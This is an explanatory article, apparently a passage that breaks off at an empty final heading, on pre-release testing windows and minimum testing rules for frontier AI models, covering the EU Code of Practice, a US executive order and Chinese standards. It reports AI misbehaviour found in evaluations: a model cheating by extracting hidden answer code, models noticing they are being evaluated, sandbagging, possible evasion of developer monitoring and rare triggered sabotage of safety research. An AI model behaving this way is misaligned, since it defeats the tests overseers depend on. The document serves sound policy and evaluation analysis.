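# Minimum testing days, compute and tokens for AI models before release

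## What is tested before release, and what a minimum would fix

A minimum testing requirement is a fixed amount of testing that an AI model must undergo before its developer may release it or put it to use. The amount can be set in days, computing, test attempts, or tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The idea grew out of a complaint that outside testers get too little time. Developers of the most capable models often let outsiders test them before release, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these testers still tend to get "days rather than weeks", although under the European Union's code of practice at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

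Most of the tests at issue are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would make severe harm more likely, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or carrying out AI research without human help. They vary considerably in how much time and money they take. In the least demanding kind, the developer compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model it has already judged safe. This takes days. A more demanding kind focuses on one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think amateurs lack and would need to make a weapon. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. In the most demanding kind, novices work through a simulated attack,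 some with the model's help and some without, which can be too expensive to do for many models.

Developers do much of this testing themselves. They also bring in external evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its overseers. Governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to a separate Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessment, outsiders may check the developer's work, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Outside evaluators depend heavily on the companies they examine. METR, whose *Evaluation reports* cover models going back to GPT-4 in 2023, takes no payment for the work, but AI companies have provided it with both access and tokens.

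Several developers have published safety frameworks that set out how test results affect the decision to release a model. In these frameworks, a developer names in advance the capability levels that would be too dangerous to release without protection. If tests indicate that a model has reached one of these levels, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When OpenAI released its o1 model, its rule was that it could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place (OpenAI, 2024). According to its more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and released them with safeguards adapted to each.

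People who run these tests have a small vocabulary of their own:

- Tokens are the units in which testers count text. A short word is usually one token, and a long one such as "counterintelligence" may be several.
- Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computing that went into training it. An agent that may use ten million tokens on a task has roughly ten times the test-time compute of one that must stop at one million.
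- Agent software, also known as a scaffold or harness, is the program around a model that lets it act as well as answer. A simple example runs the commands that the model writes and shows it what happened.
- A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Outside testers of o1 worked on a near-final checkpoint, and OpenAI released a later one after judging that the test results still applied.
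- Elicitation is work to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it a Python interpreter, or by having it write several answers and keeping the best.

### A test campaign from start to finish

Evaluators do much of their work before they see the model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments, and even drafts the report, before it connects to the model, because release dates leave so little time afterwards. But the final prompts, tool settings and ways around refusals depend on how the particular model behaves, so evaluators have to work these out during the testing window, the calendar time between an evaluator's first access and the date its findings are due.

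The evaluator then connects to the model, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The version of the model and the materials provided with it matter a great deal. For a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. Access is not always this good. If the developer limits the rate of requests, an agent can stall mid-task, and whatever it was doing may have expired by the time it resumes. The evaluator then has a testing window but little usable access, meaning time in which it can run the right model at the speed its tests need.

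Evaluators then start debugging. A run is one attempt by the model at one task, and early runs can reveal faults unrelated to the model. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list several: agent software that accidentally cuts off part of the instructions, scoring scripts that mark answers wrongly, and token limits set too low. Evaluators make fixes using a separate set of practice tasks, to avoid tuning the model to the tasks that count. Under METR's procedure, they continue until they have dealt with every superficial fault, and with either all the major types of failure or at least the top five. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and described them as "reasoned guesses".

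Running the tests whose results count can be one of the shorter parts of an evaluation. UK AISI's quick, automated tests take a few days to complete, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.

Someone also has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. METR's guidelines call for a written explanation of every run that fell short of the best possible score. Odd patterns deserve a second look. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task may have crashed, guessed luckily, or been given ambiguous instructions. If the reader finds a superficial fault, the evaluator fixes it and repeats the run, continues from the point of failure, or counts the run as a success. This stage suffers badly when the testing period is short. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build their own test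 software or repeat failed tests.

The evaluator then writes up the findings and sends them to the developer, who needs time to act on them. If a safeguard is weak, somebody has to strengthen it and test it again, and a report that arrives the evening before launch can do little more than record the problem. Worrying results also make testing take longer, so a fixed schedule is most likely to cut testing short for the models that need it most. UK AISI, for example, moves from automated tests to one or two weeks of manual work when the first results suggest a relevant jump in capability, and to several weeks of expert testing if the concern persists.

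### Why a failed test is ambiguous

A model asked to break into a practice server may score zero because it lacks the skill. It may also score zero because it has the skill but refuses on ethical grounds, runs out of tokens, or never sees the last paragraph of its instructions.

METR's guidelines divide such failures into "spurious" ones, which a small fix would remove on almost any task, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Some habits fall in between because they help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. The distinction is sensible but somewhat imprecise, because a "real" failure may only mean that nobody has yet thought of the right tool. Better elicitation can make a considerable difference. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* refers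 to research in which it improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack on The Last Ones, a simulated network. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at ten million tokens would have recorded only failures, and would have been wrong to conclude that no model could complete the attack.

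A model that fails when it reaches a token limit may also fail with a higher limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model, "Model E", hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Doubling the limit made almost no difference to its success rate. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs with a budget of five million tokens ended because the budget ran out. When the researchers repeated those 21 without the cut-off, some agents did substantially better and others did not. The other 39 runs had ended because the agent declared itself finished. A bigger budget would not have helped one of those agents, which decided that its job contained 49 items when there were millions, submitted 49 answers, and left nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

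The tester could not have identified the kind of failure from the score alone in any of these cases. Someone had to run a further experiment or read the transcript.

### Testing that is adequate for a claim

More testing can always turn up something new, so "enough testing" has to mean enough for some purpose. Testing is adequate when it is good enough to support the specific safety claim on which a release decision rests. "This model is safe" is too broad for that purpose. UK AISI, the British government institute, considered the science too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe. When it tested o1 with its American counterpart, the two institutes called their findings preliminary and a partial assessment at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A claim that the model cannot give meaningful help with biological weapons is more workable, because a reviewer can ask which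 tests bear on it, what they assume, and whether the conclusion goes further than the results.

Testing can be inadequate for one claim and still help to support another. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those runs, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

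METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It thought the evidence as a whole was good enough for this coarser claim, even though the testing could not produce a number. More days or tokens spent in the same way would probably not have produced one, because the problems were with the tasks and how to score the cheating.

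METR's 2024 guidelines include a practical check on whether testing was adequate. Evaluators should be willing to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team should then try to improve it. Evaluators who spent the whole testing period debugging could not honestly make that declaration.

### What makes a figure a minimum

A minimum, or floor, is cruder than this. The rule-maker sets an amount of testing in advance, and the developer may not release the model until that much testing is done, whatever the developer wants to claim.

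A figure such as 30 days can mean different things in different rules. As a minimum, it means that evaluators must have tested the model for at least 30 days before release. As a usual practice, it means that evaluators tend to get about 30 days, but a developer who gives them three has broken no rule. As a maximum review time, it means that the tester, such as a government office, must finish within 30 days, after which the developer may go ahead even if the office never began its review. As a waiting period, it means that 30 days must pass before anyone may use the model, whether or not anybody tests it in the meantime. Waiting may be useful for other reasons, such as giving companies time to repair their own software, but it produces evidence about the model only if someone uses the time to collect it.

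A minimum needs to specify what is counted and which version of the model is tested. Thirty days of testing could mean 30 calendar days or 30 days of usable access, and the model tested could be the version planned for release or an earlier checkpoint. Ten million tokens could be the limit for each run or the total for the whole campaign. In a campaign of 500 runs, the first reading allows 500 times as many tokens as the second.

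A proposed minimum, whether in days, compute and tokens, or runs, raises three questions. Is more of the unit associated with more adequate testing? Can a developer or an evaluator reach the figure without learning anything about the model? Does the figure at least rule out testing that is plainly too thin, even though reaching it proves little by itself?

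## How many days evaluators have had before major releases

Public information about testing windows is scattered across reports by developers and evaluators. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (June 2026) compiles it for releases from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An AI model did the research. Chen spot-checked and corrected it, and advised readers who need verified information to consult the original sources.

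The original sources agree with the list for two models. OpenAI (2025) reported the same seven days for GPT-4.5 in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same details about UK AISI and Apollo Research. Most of the other durations below rely on Chen's quotations. The table also includes what evaluators said they could not do. For o1-preview, this information comes from METR's own summary of its results. A dash means only that Chen quotes no such statement.

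CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated access | What the evaluator said it could not do | Source for access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Put a confident upper limit on the model's capabilities | Chen |
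| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | — | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | Give more than limited safety assurances | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | — | Chen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | — | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | — | Charnock and colleagues |
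| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | — | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | — | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | — | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Rule out sabotage that is very rare or waits for a trigger | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint 12 days before release | Give any formal assessment | Anthropic |
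| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | — | Chen |

In seven of these ten releases, an evaluator had eight days or less. The three exceptions were all OpenAI releases from 2025. METR had two or three weeks to evaluate each of them, up from about a week for the earlier o1-preview and GPT-4.5. The stated testing periods for Anthropic's models stayed at around a week or less. It is harder to say what has happened since, because when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it listed the versions and materials it had received but gave no dates.

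Even METR's pre-release access to GPT-5 lasted at most 20 business days, the figure in the EU's code of practice. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August. But it shared preliminary results on 1 August, and Chen could not tell from public information whether METR still had access after that.

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period. Three weeks contain 15 working days, so OpenAI may have counted working days while METR counted calendar weeks, but neither passage Chen quotes includes this explanation. A minimum of "15 days" would be similarly ambiguous unless it specified working or calendar days.

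### What evaluators could do in a week

METR received o1-mini, a smaller model, on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September. It finished testing both on 9 September, three days before launch. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A few days of testing could not show what the models might manage for somebody who spent longer on them. This is a serious gap, because release decisions usually rest on a claim about what a model cannot do.

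METR ran what it called "quick experiments" on GPT-4.5, using agent software optimized for a different model, o1, and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results and explained how to interpret them. METR's own results seemed consistent with these, which METR said made its findings more robust, and it thought checking developers' internal results was a promising approach. The same seven days can therefore yield more or less evidence depending on what the developer provides alongside the model.

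METR cautioned that testing a model after training supports only limited assurances. Stronger assurances might require testing the model during development, or testing it for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). More time for testing after training would not make up for a lack of testing during it. METR wrote in its newsletter that it received the checkpoint "a week prior to model release", so its testing seems to have run more or less up to the launch. That would have left OpenAI little time to act on anything METR found.

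In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described the risk that later models would behave better in tests only because they had learned to evade the developer's monitoring. METR considered it impossible to check for this in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Longer windows reported by companies

Some companies report longer windows. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded the longest continuous access each company gave any external evaluator before release. For GPT-5 this was more than two weeks and at most three, which fits METR's account. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro it was more than three weeks and at most five, and for xAI's Grok-4 it was more than five weeks.

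The Google and xAI figures are difficult to assess. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them how they used the time, and the institute relied partly on the companies' own survey answers. The institute lists external evaluation as "not mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

The indicator also counts only the longest access any evaluator had, so a developer that gave one evaluator five weeks and five others three days each would score the same as one that gave all six of them five weeks. Evaluators with continuous access can still face usage limits. Google gave its evaluators higher quotas than paying customers but capped their use, for instance by requests per minute or tokens per day. xAI described similar caps.

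### Complaints about rushed testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed its own safety tests of GPT-4o in a single week, despite complaints from employees. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

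OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful and OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete them but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had prepared by doing dry runs in the weeks beforehand and arranging for human evaluators in different cities to be ready. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team warned the advisers who would review the results that they would have little time.

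These preparations make the week seem more adequate, since an evaluator with its tests ready and a safe alternative to launch can do a lot in seven days. But the same team member recalled the team's verdict afterwards as "Let's not do it again," and said the company was rethinking its whole approach.

External red-teamers began working with GPT-4o in early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch by Chen's estimate. Counting from that first outside access gives a testing period of roughly ten weeks, but the red-teamers were using snapshots from different stages of training. The catastrophic-risk tests took only one week, because the team running them was waiting for the model that OpenAI meant to release.

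In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article's opening, which said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate the latest models, compared with several months previously. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months and o3 for days, and attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, and quoted one as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

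The comparison with GPT-4 is somewhat rough. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but Chen found no statement of how long any of them had access. Much of their work was also open-ended probing, which is hard to compare with a fixed set of agent tasks. METR had at least 15 days with o3. If that figure and the Financial Times report are both right, different testers of the same model had very different amounts of time, and a single number for "the testing window" would be misleading.

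Anthropic also said that, under time pressure, its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyze results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests, but did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. It warned that if timelines stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

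### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of an evaluator running short of time. Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it was being evaluated. This undermines both good and bad results for an evaluator looking for scheming, because the evaluator cannot tell whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. The statement Apollo wrote with Anthropic for the system card adds that its testing should not count as evidence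 for or against the model's alignment.

The statement does not specify how long Apollo had to test the model. Twelve days passed between the first checkpoint and the release, but according to Chen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time. The release would have met a rule requiring ten days of external access, counted from the first checkpoint, even though Apollo's access produced no assessment.

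More days would probably have helped here, but time may not have been the only constraint. Anthropic's researchers investigated the same problem by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test and observing what it did. Outside evaluators can do this only if they have access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often have black-box access, meaning they can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot examine its internals.

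UK AISI reported findings on Opus 4.6 after three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances of this. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI asked it to pick which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

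Apollo saw frequent remarks about testing, while UK AISI saw few. The discrepancy may be due to different scenarios or different checkpoints, but three working days, or a little more, is not long to find out. UK AISI listed several limitations of its testing. The model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when confident that nobody would catch it. It might also have behaved differently because it knew it was in a test. The institute had tried a limited number of scenarios, all of them about sabotaging safety research.

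One evaluator published a narrow result and stated its limits, while another decided it had nothing reliable to report. Both responses seem methodologically reasonable to me, and neither delayed the release.

### The US-first request

In September 2026 UK AISI lost early access to some models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation by publication. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month.

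The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Outsiders could not easily check what the policy was. In August, the White House had finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

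If the reports are right, UK AISI had no testing time before these models launched. It could presumably test the public versions afterwards, but that is a poor substitute. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that rate limits may keep evaluators from collecting enough runs for statistically significant results. Users would also already have access to any dangerous capability the evaluators found.

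Some outside testing continued. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated the day of the model's launch, that METR did in partnership with Anthropic.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give the British government early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not guarantee the institute a testing period of any particular length.

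The episode also shows a problem with any minimum set in days. When one government insists on testing first, other evaluators get only the days that remain. If a rule required 20 days of testing before release and US agencies used the first 17 alone, the British institute would again have only three.

### What the record leaves out

Chen leaves out the many models whose external testing was of undisclosed length, and warns that the remaining entries may not represent the industry. It is hard to guess which way this skews the data, because evaluators may be more likely to mention a testing period when it was too short, while developers may be more likely to mention one when it was respectable.

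Chen also warns that access seven days before launch does not mean seven days of testing. UK AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday. That left the institute five working days to both test the model and write up its findings. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", so it may have spent less than half of that week attacking the model.

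Developers also usually review what evaluators publish about their limits. OpenAI required its communications and legal staff to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI has the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report go into a system card. Readers may therefore never learn that an evaluator thought it had far too little time, so a dash in the table is weak evidence that it had enough.

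## Minimums in rules and proposals

Several rules and proposals would partly limit the developer's control over how long testing lasts, or at least give evaluators a figure to cite. The best-known figure, 20 business days, comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) and also appears in AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluators. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 (2026) provides for voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days. Chinese standards specify numbers of test questions instead of days.

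Other figures come from a November 2026 debate about how soon AI companies should use new models in their own research. Anna Wang proposed a waiting period of X days in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period of its own.

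| Text | Number | What starts and stops the clock | Whom it binds | Is it a minimum for testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 20 business days, as an example | No stated start; testing must end before the model goes on the market | Developers that sign | No, a benchmark |
| AEF-1 | 20 business days, "often necessary" | Covers the stages of an evaluation | Nobody by law | No, a benchmark |
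| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Government access to the model | Developers that volunteer | No, a maximum |
| TC260-003 (China) | 2,000 test questions, 1,000 sampled answers | No clock | Providers of generative AI services to the public in China | Yes, but mostly for forbidden content |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | Starts after training | US frontier developers, if Congress passes a law | No, a waiting period |
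| Anthropic's own commitment | 14 days | Starts after training | Anthropic, voluntarily | No, a waiting period |
| Wang | X days, from 10 to perhaps 90 | Starts when the developer registers the model with an auditor | Developers of covered models, if a legislature adopts it | Yes, in intent |

### The EU's 20 business days

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These companies must evaluate their models, but the Act does not specify for how long. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in this kind of detail.

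Companies that sign the Code agree to give their evaluation teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The time needed depends on the risk, the test method, and how new the method is. The Code gives 20 business days or more as an example of what would be appropriate for most risks and test methods. A company that allowed five days would not automatically break the Code, but it would need to explain why five days suited that risk and method.

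Some other time limits are fixed requirements rather than examples. A signatory must confirm its safety framework, the document describing how it manages these risks, at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must then give the EU's AI Office access to it within five business days. The looser wording on testing was therefore probably deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for it. Automated question sets can take a few days and expert testing several weeks, so any single figure would be too long for some tests and too short for others.

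The Code does not specify when the period starts. Test design counts toward it, and evaluators can do much of that before they get access to the model, as UK AISI does. Twenty business days might therefore include only a week or two with the model. The end is clearer, because a signatory must complete its full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. If the assessment finds an unacceptable risk, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the risk again, but the Code does not set a number of days for this.

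The 20 days for different risks can also overlap. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. Different teams can work on these at the same time, so one four-week period could cover all of them.

The example does not cover the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories must run throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose themselves, such as a certain date or amount of training. These can be simple automated tests, and the Code's detailed requirements for evaluations, including those on time, do not apply to them. This is sensible for routine monitoring, but anyone reading a developer's report would still need to check which kind of evaluation produced a given result.

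### Compute under the Code

For compute, the Code requires only "adequate" budgets, large enough for sufficiently long runs and for running tests in parallel and repeating them. Evaluation teams must also have enough staff and engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. These requirements closely match the problems evaluators run into during short testing windows, but they include no figures.

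A separate requirement on elicitation makes "adequate" more specific. Signatories must be at least as able to get results out of the model as the malicious actors in their own risk scenarios. The Code mentions adjusting test-time compute, rate limits and agent software as ways to do this. If a developer's scenario involves a criminal group that could use 100 million tokens in an attack, a test that stopped at ten million would be difficult to defend, although neither figure appears in the Code. A developer could weaken the requirement by assuming a group with fewer resources, so a reviewer would have to examine the scenario as well as the number of tokens used in testing.

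Signatories must also test the model in the way they expect people to use it. If a developer plans to sell a model inside a coding agent, its evaluators need equivalent agent software and tools. Without that software, an evaluator with plenty of time and tokens would meet only part of the standard.

### When the Code allows release without outside testing

Signatories normally have to bring in independent external evaluators and give them adequate access, information and time. There are two exceptions.

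One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already judged acceptable, called a safe reference model in the Code. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. The developer must also know the reference model well, for example from having built it, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

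The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, behavior or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to make the risk materially worse. If the developer is uncertain about the scores or the reference model, it must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

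The exemption applies to each risk separately. A developer might skip outside testing for harmful manipulation because the new model is no more persuasive than the old one, but still need it for cyberattacks because the new model is better at hacking. A cheaper and weaker version of an existing model should generally qualify fairly easily, but a new flagship that beats its predecessor on most benchmarks should not.

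The lightweight benchmarks are the weak point. They are supposed to be state of the art, but evaluators are most likely to miss an ability that better elicitation would reveal when the test is quick. A developer that underestimated its new model could conclude that the model needed no outside testing, and then no outsider would have the chance to discover the mistake. The safety margin helps only if the developer has some idea how large the mistake could be.

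If a reference model later turns out not to have been safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is much longer than the 20 business days the missing tests might have taken.

The other exception is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If the search fails, the developer must consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and may then release the model without any outside evaluation. The Code therefore sets no minimum amount of external testing in such cases, which seems hard to avoid as long as few organizations can do the work.

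### What signing means, and what the Commission can do

Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognized way to show that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act, and it gives the AI Office a standard to check against. Under the Code's terms, however, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

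Fines come from the AI Act, not the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A short testing window would probably matter as evidence that a company had not evaluated its model properly. It would be harder to treat as an offense in itself, since the Act specifies no number of days and the Code gives one only as an example.

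The Commission's power to run its own tests may therefore be more important than the 20-day figure. The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting in April on how this power should work, welcomed provisions for the same access that a provider gives its own employees. It argued that access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior, is particularly important for finding risks that testers cannot identify through an API alone. It cited METR's evaluation of o3, which METR described as "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

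The Code has not yet brought external testing windows up to 20 business days. About seven months after its publication, UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. This does not show that Anthropic broke the Code, since the 20-day figure is only an example and other teams may have had longer, but it shows that an example gives an individual evaluator little protection. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun at the time. They are now in force, but it is too early to judge how the figure will affect testing windows.

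### The standard for external evaluators

AEF-1 is worded more narrowly than the Code. In the passage Chen quotes, at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". The Code's example covers most risks and methods, however new the model is, and the Code deals with familiar models through its exemption. Under AEF-1's wording, an evaluator could reasonably spend less time on a minor update without needing an exemption.

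Both passages describe how long good work tends to take. An evaluator negotiating with a developer can cite them to support a request for four weeks. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for access has little power to insist, and the wording "often necessary" lets the developer reply that this case is an exception.

### The American maximum

Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum for government access, not a minimum. Developers can choose to give the US government access to their models for up to 30 days, so a two-day review would comply.

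A maximum mainly protects the developer, which might be reluctant to volunteer a model for a review with no end date. It could indirectly increase testing if it led more developers to volunteer, but it cannot guarantee a tester any particular amount of time.

A maximum can also conflict with a minimum. Twenty business days take up 28 calendar days if there are no public holidays. Under a limit of 30 calendar days, a government tester that followed the EU's example would leave the developer two days to respond to the findings, and one or two holidays would use up those days.

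The White House's testing framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a minimum, what would start the testing period, or how it relates to the order's 30 days. Even a good minimum would be of limited use to the public if it were unpublished, because outsiders could not tell whether a developer had met it.

### China's minimum number of questions

China sets minimums, but for questions and answers rather than testing days, compute or tokens. TC260-003, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks listed in the document, which range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider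 then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable.

The document also requires refusal tests. The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and must sample at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

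A later national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not mandatory. The figures still have more force than a recommendation alone, because providers of many public services must submit a security assessment to the authorities before launch.

It is easy to check whether a provider has met these minimums, and the sample is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. If 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, the share in a random sample of 1,000 will usually be within about two percentage points of that. At one minute per answer, one person could check all 1,000 in about 17 hours.

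The design is better suited to testing for forbidden content than for dangerous capabilities. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which a censor or a customer-service manager might tolerate, but a single working weapon design may be enough to change the release decision. Most of the questions can also be answered in one reply, while an agent may need hours and millions of tokens to break into a network. A service could meet every numerical requirement in the document without being tested on a task like that.

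### Waiting periods before internal use

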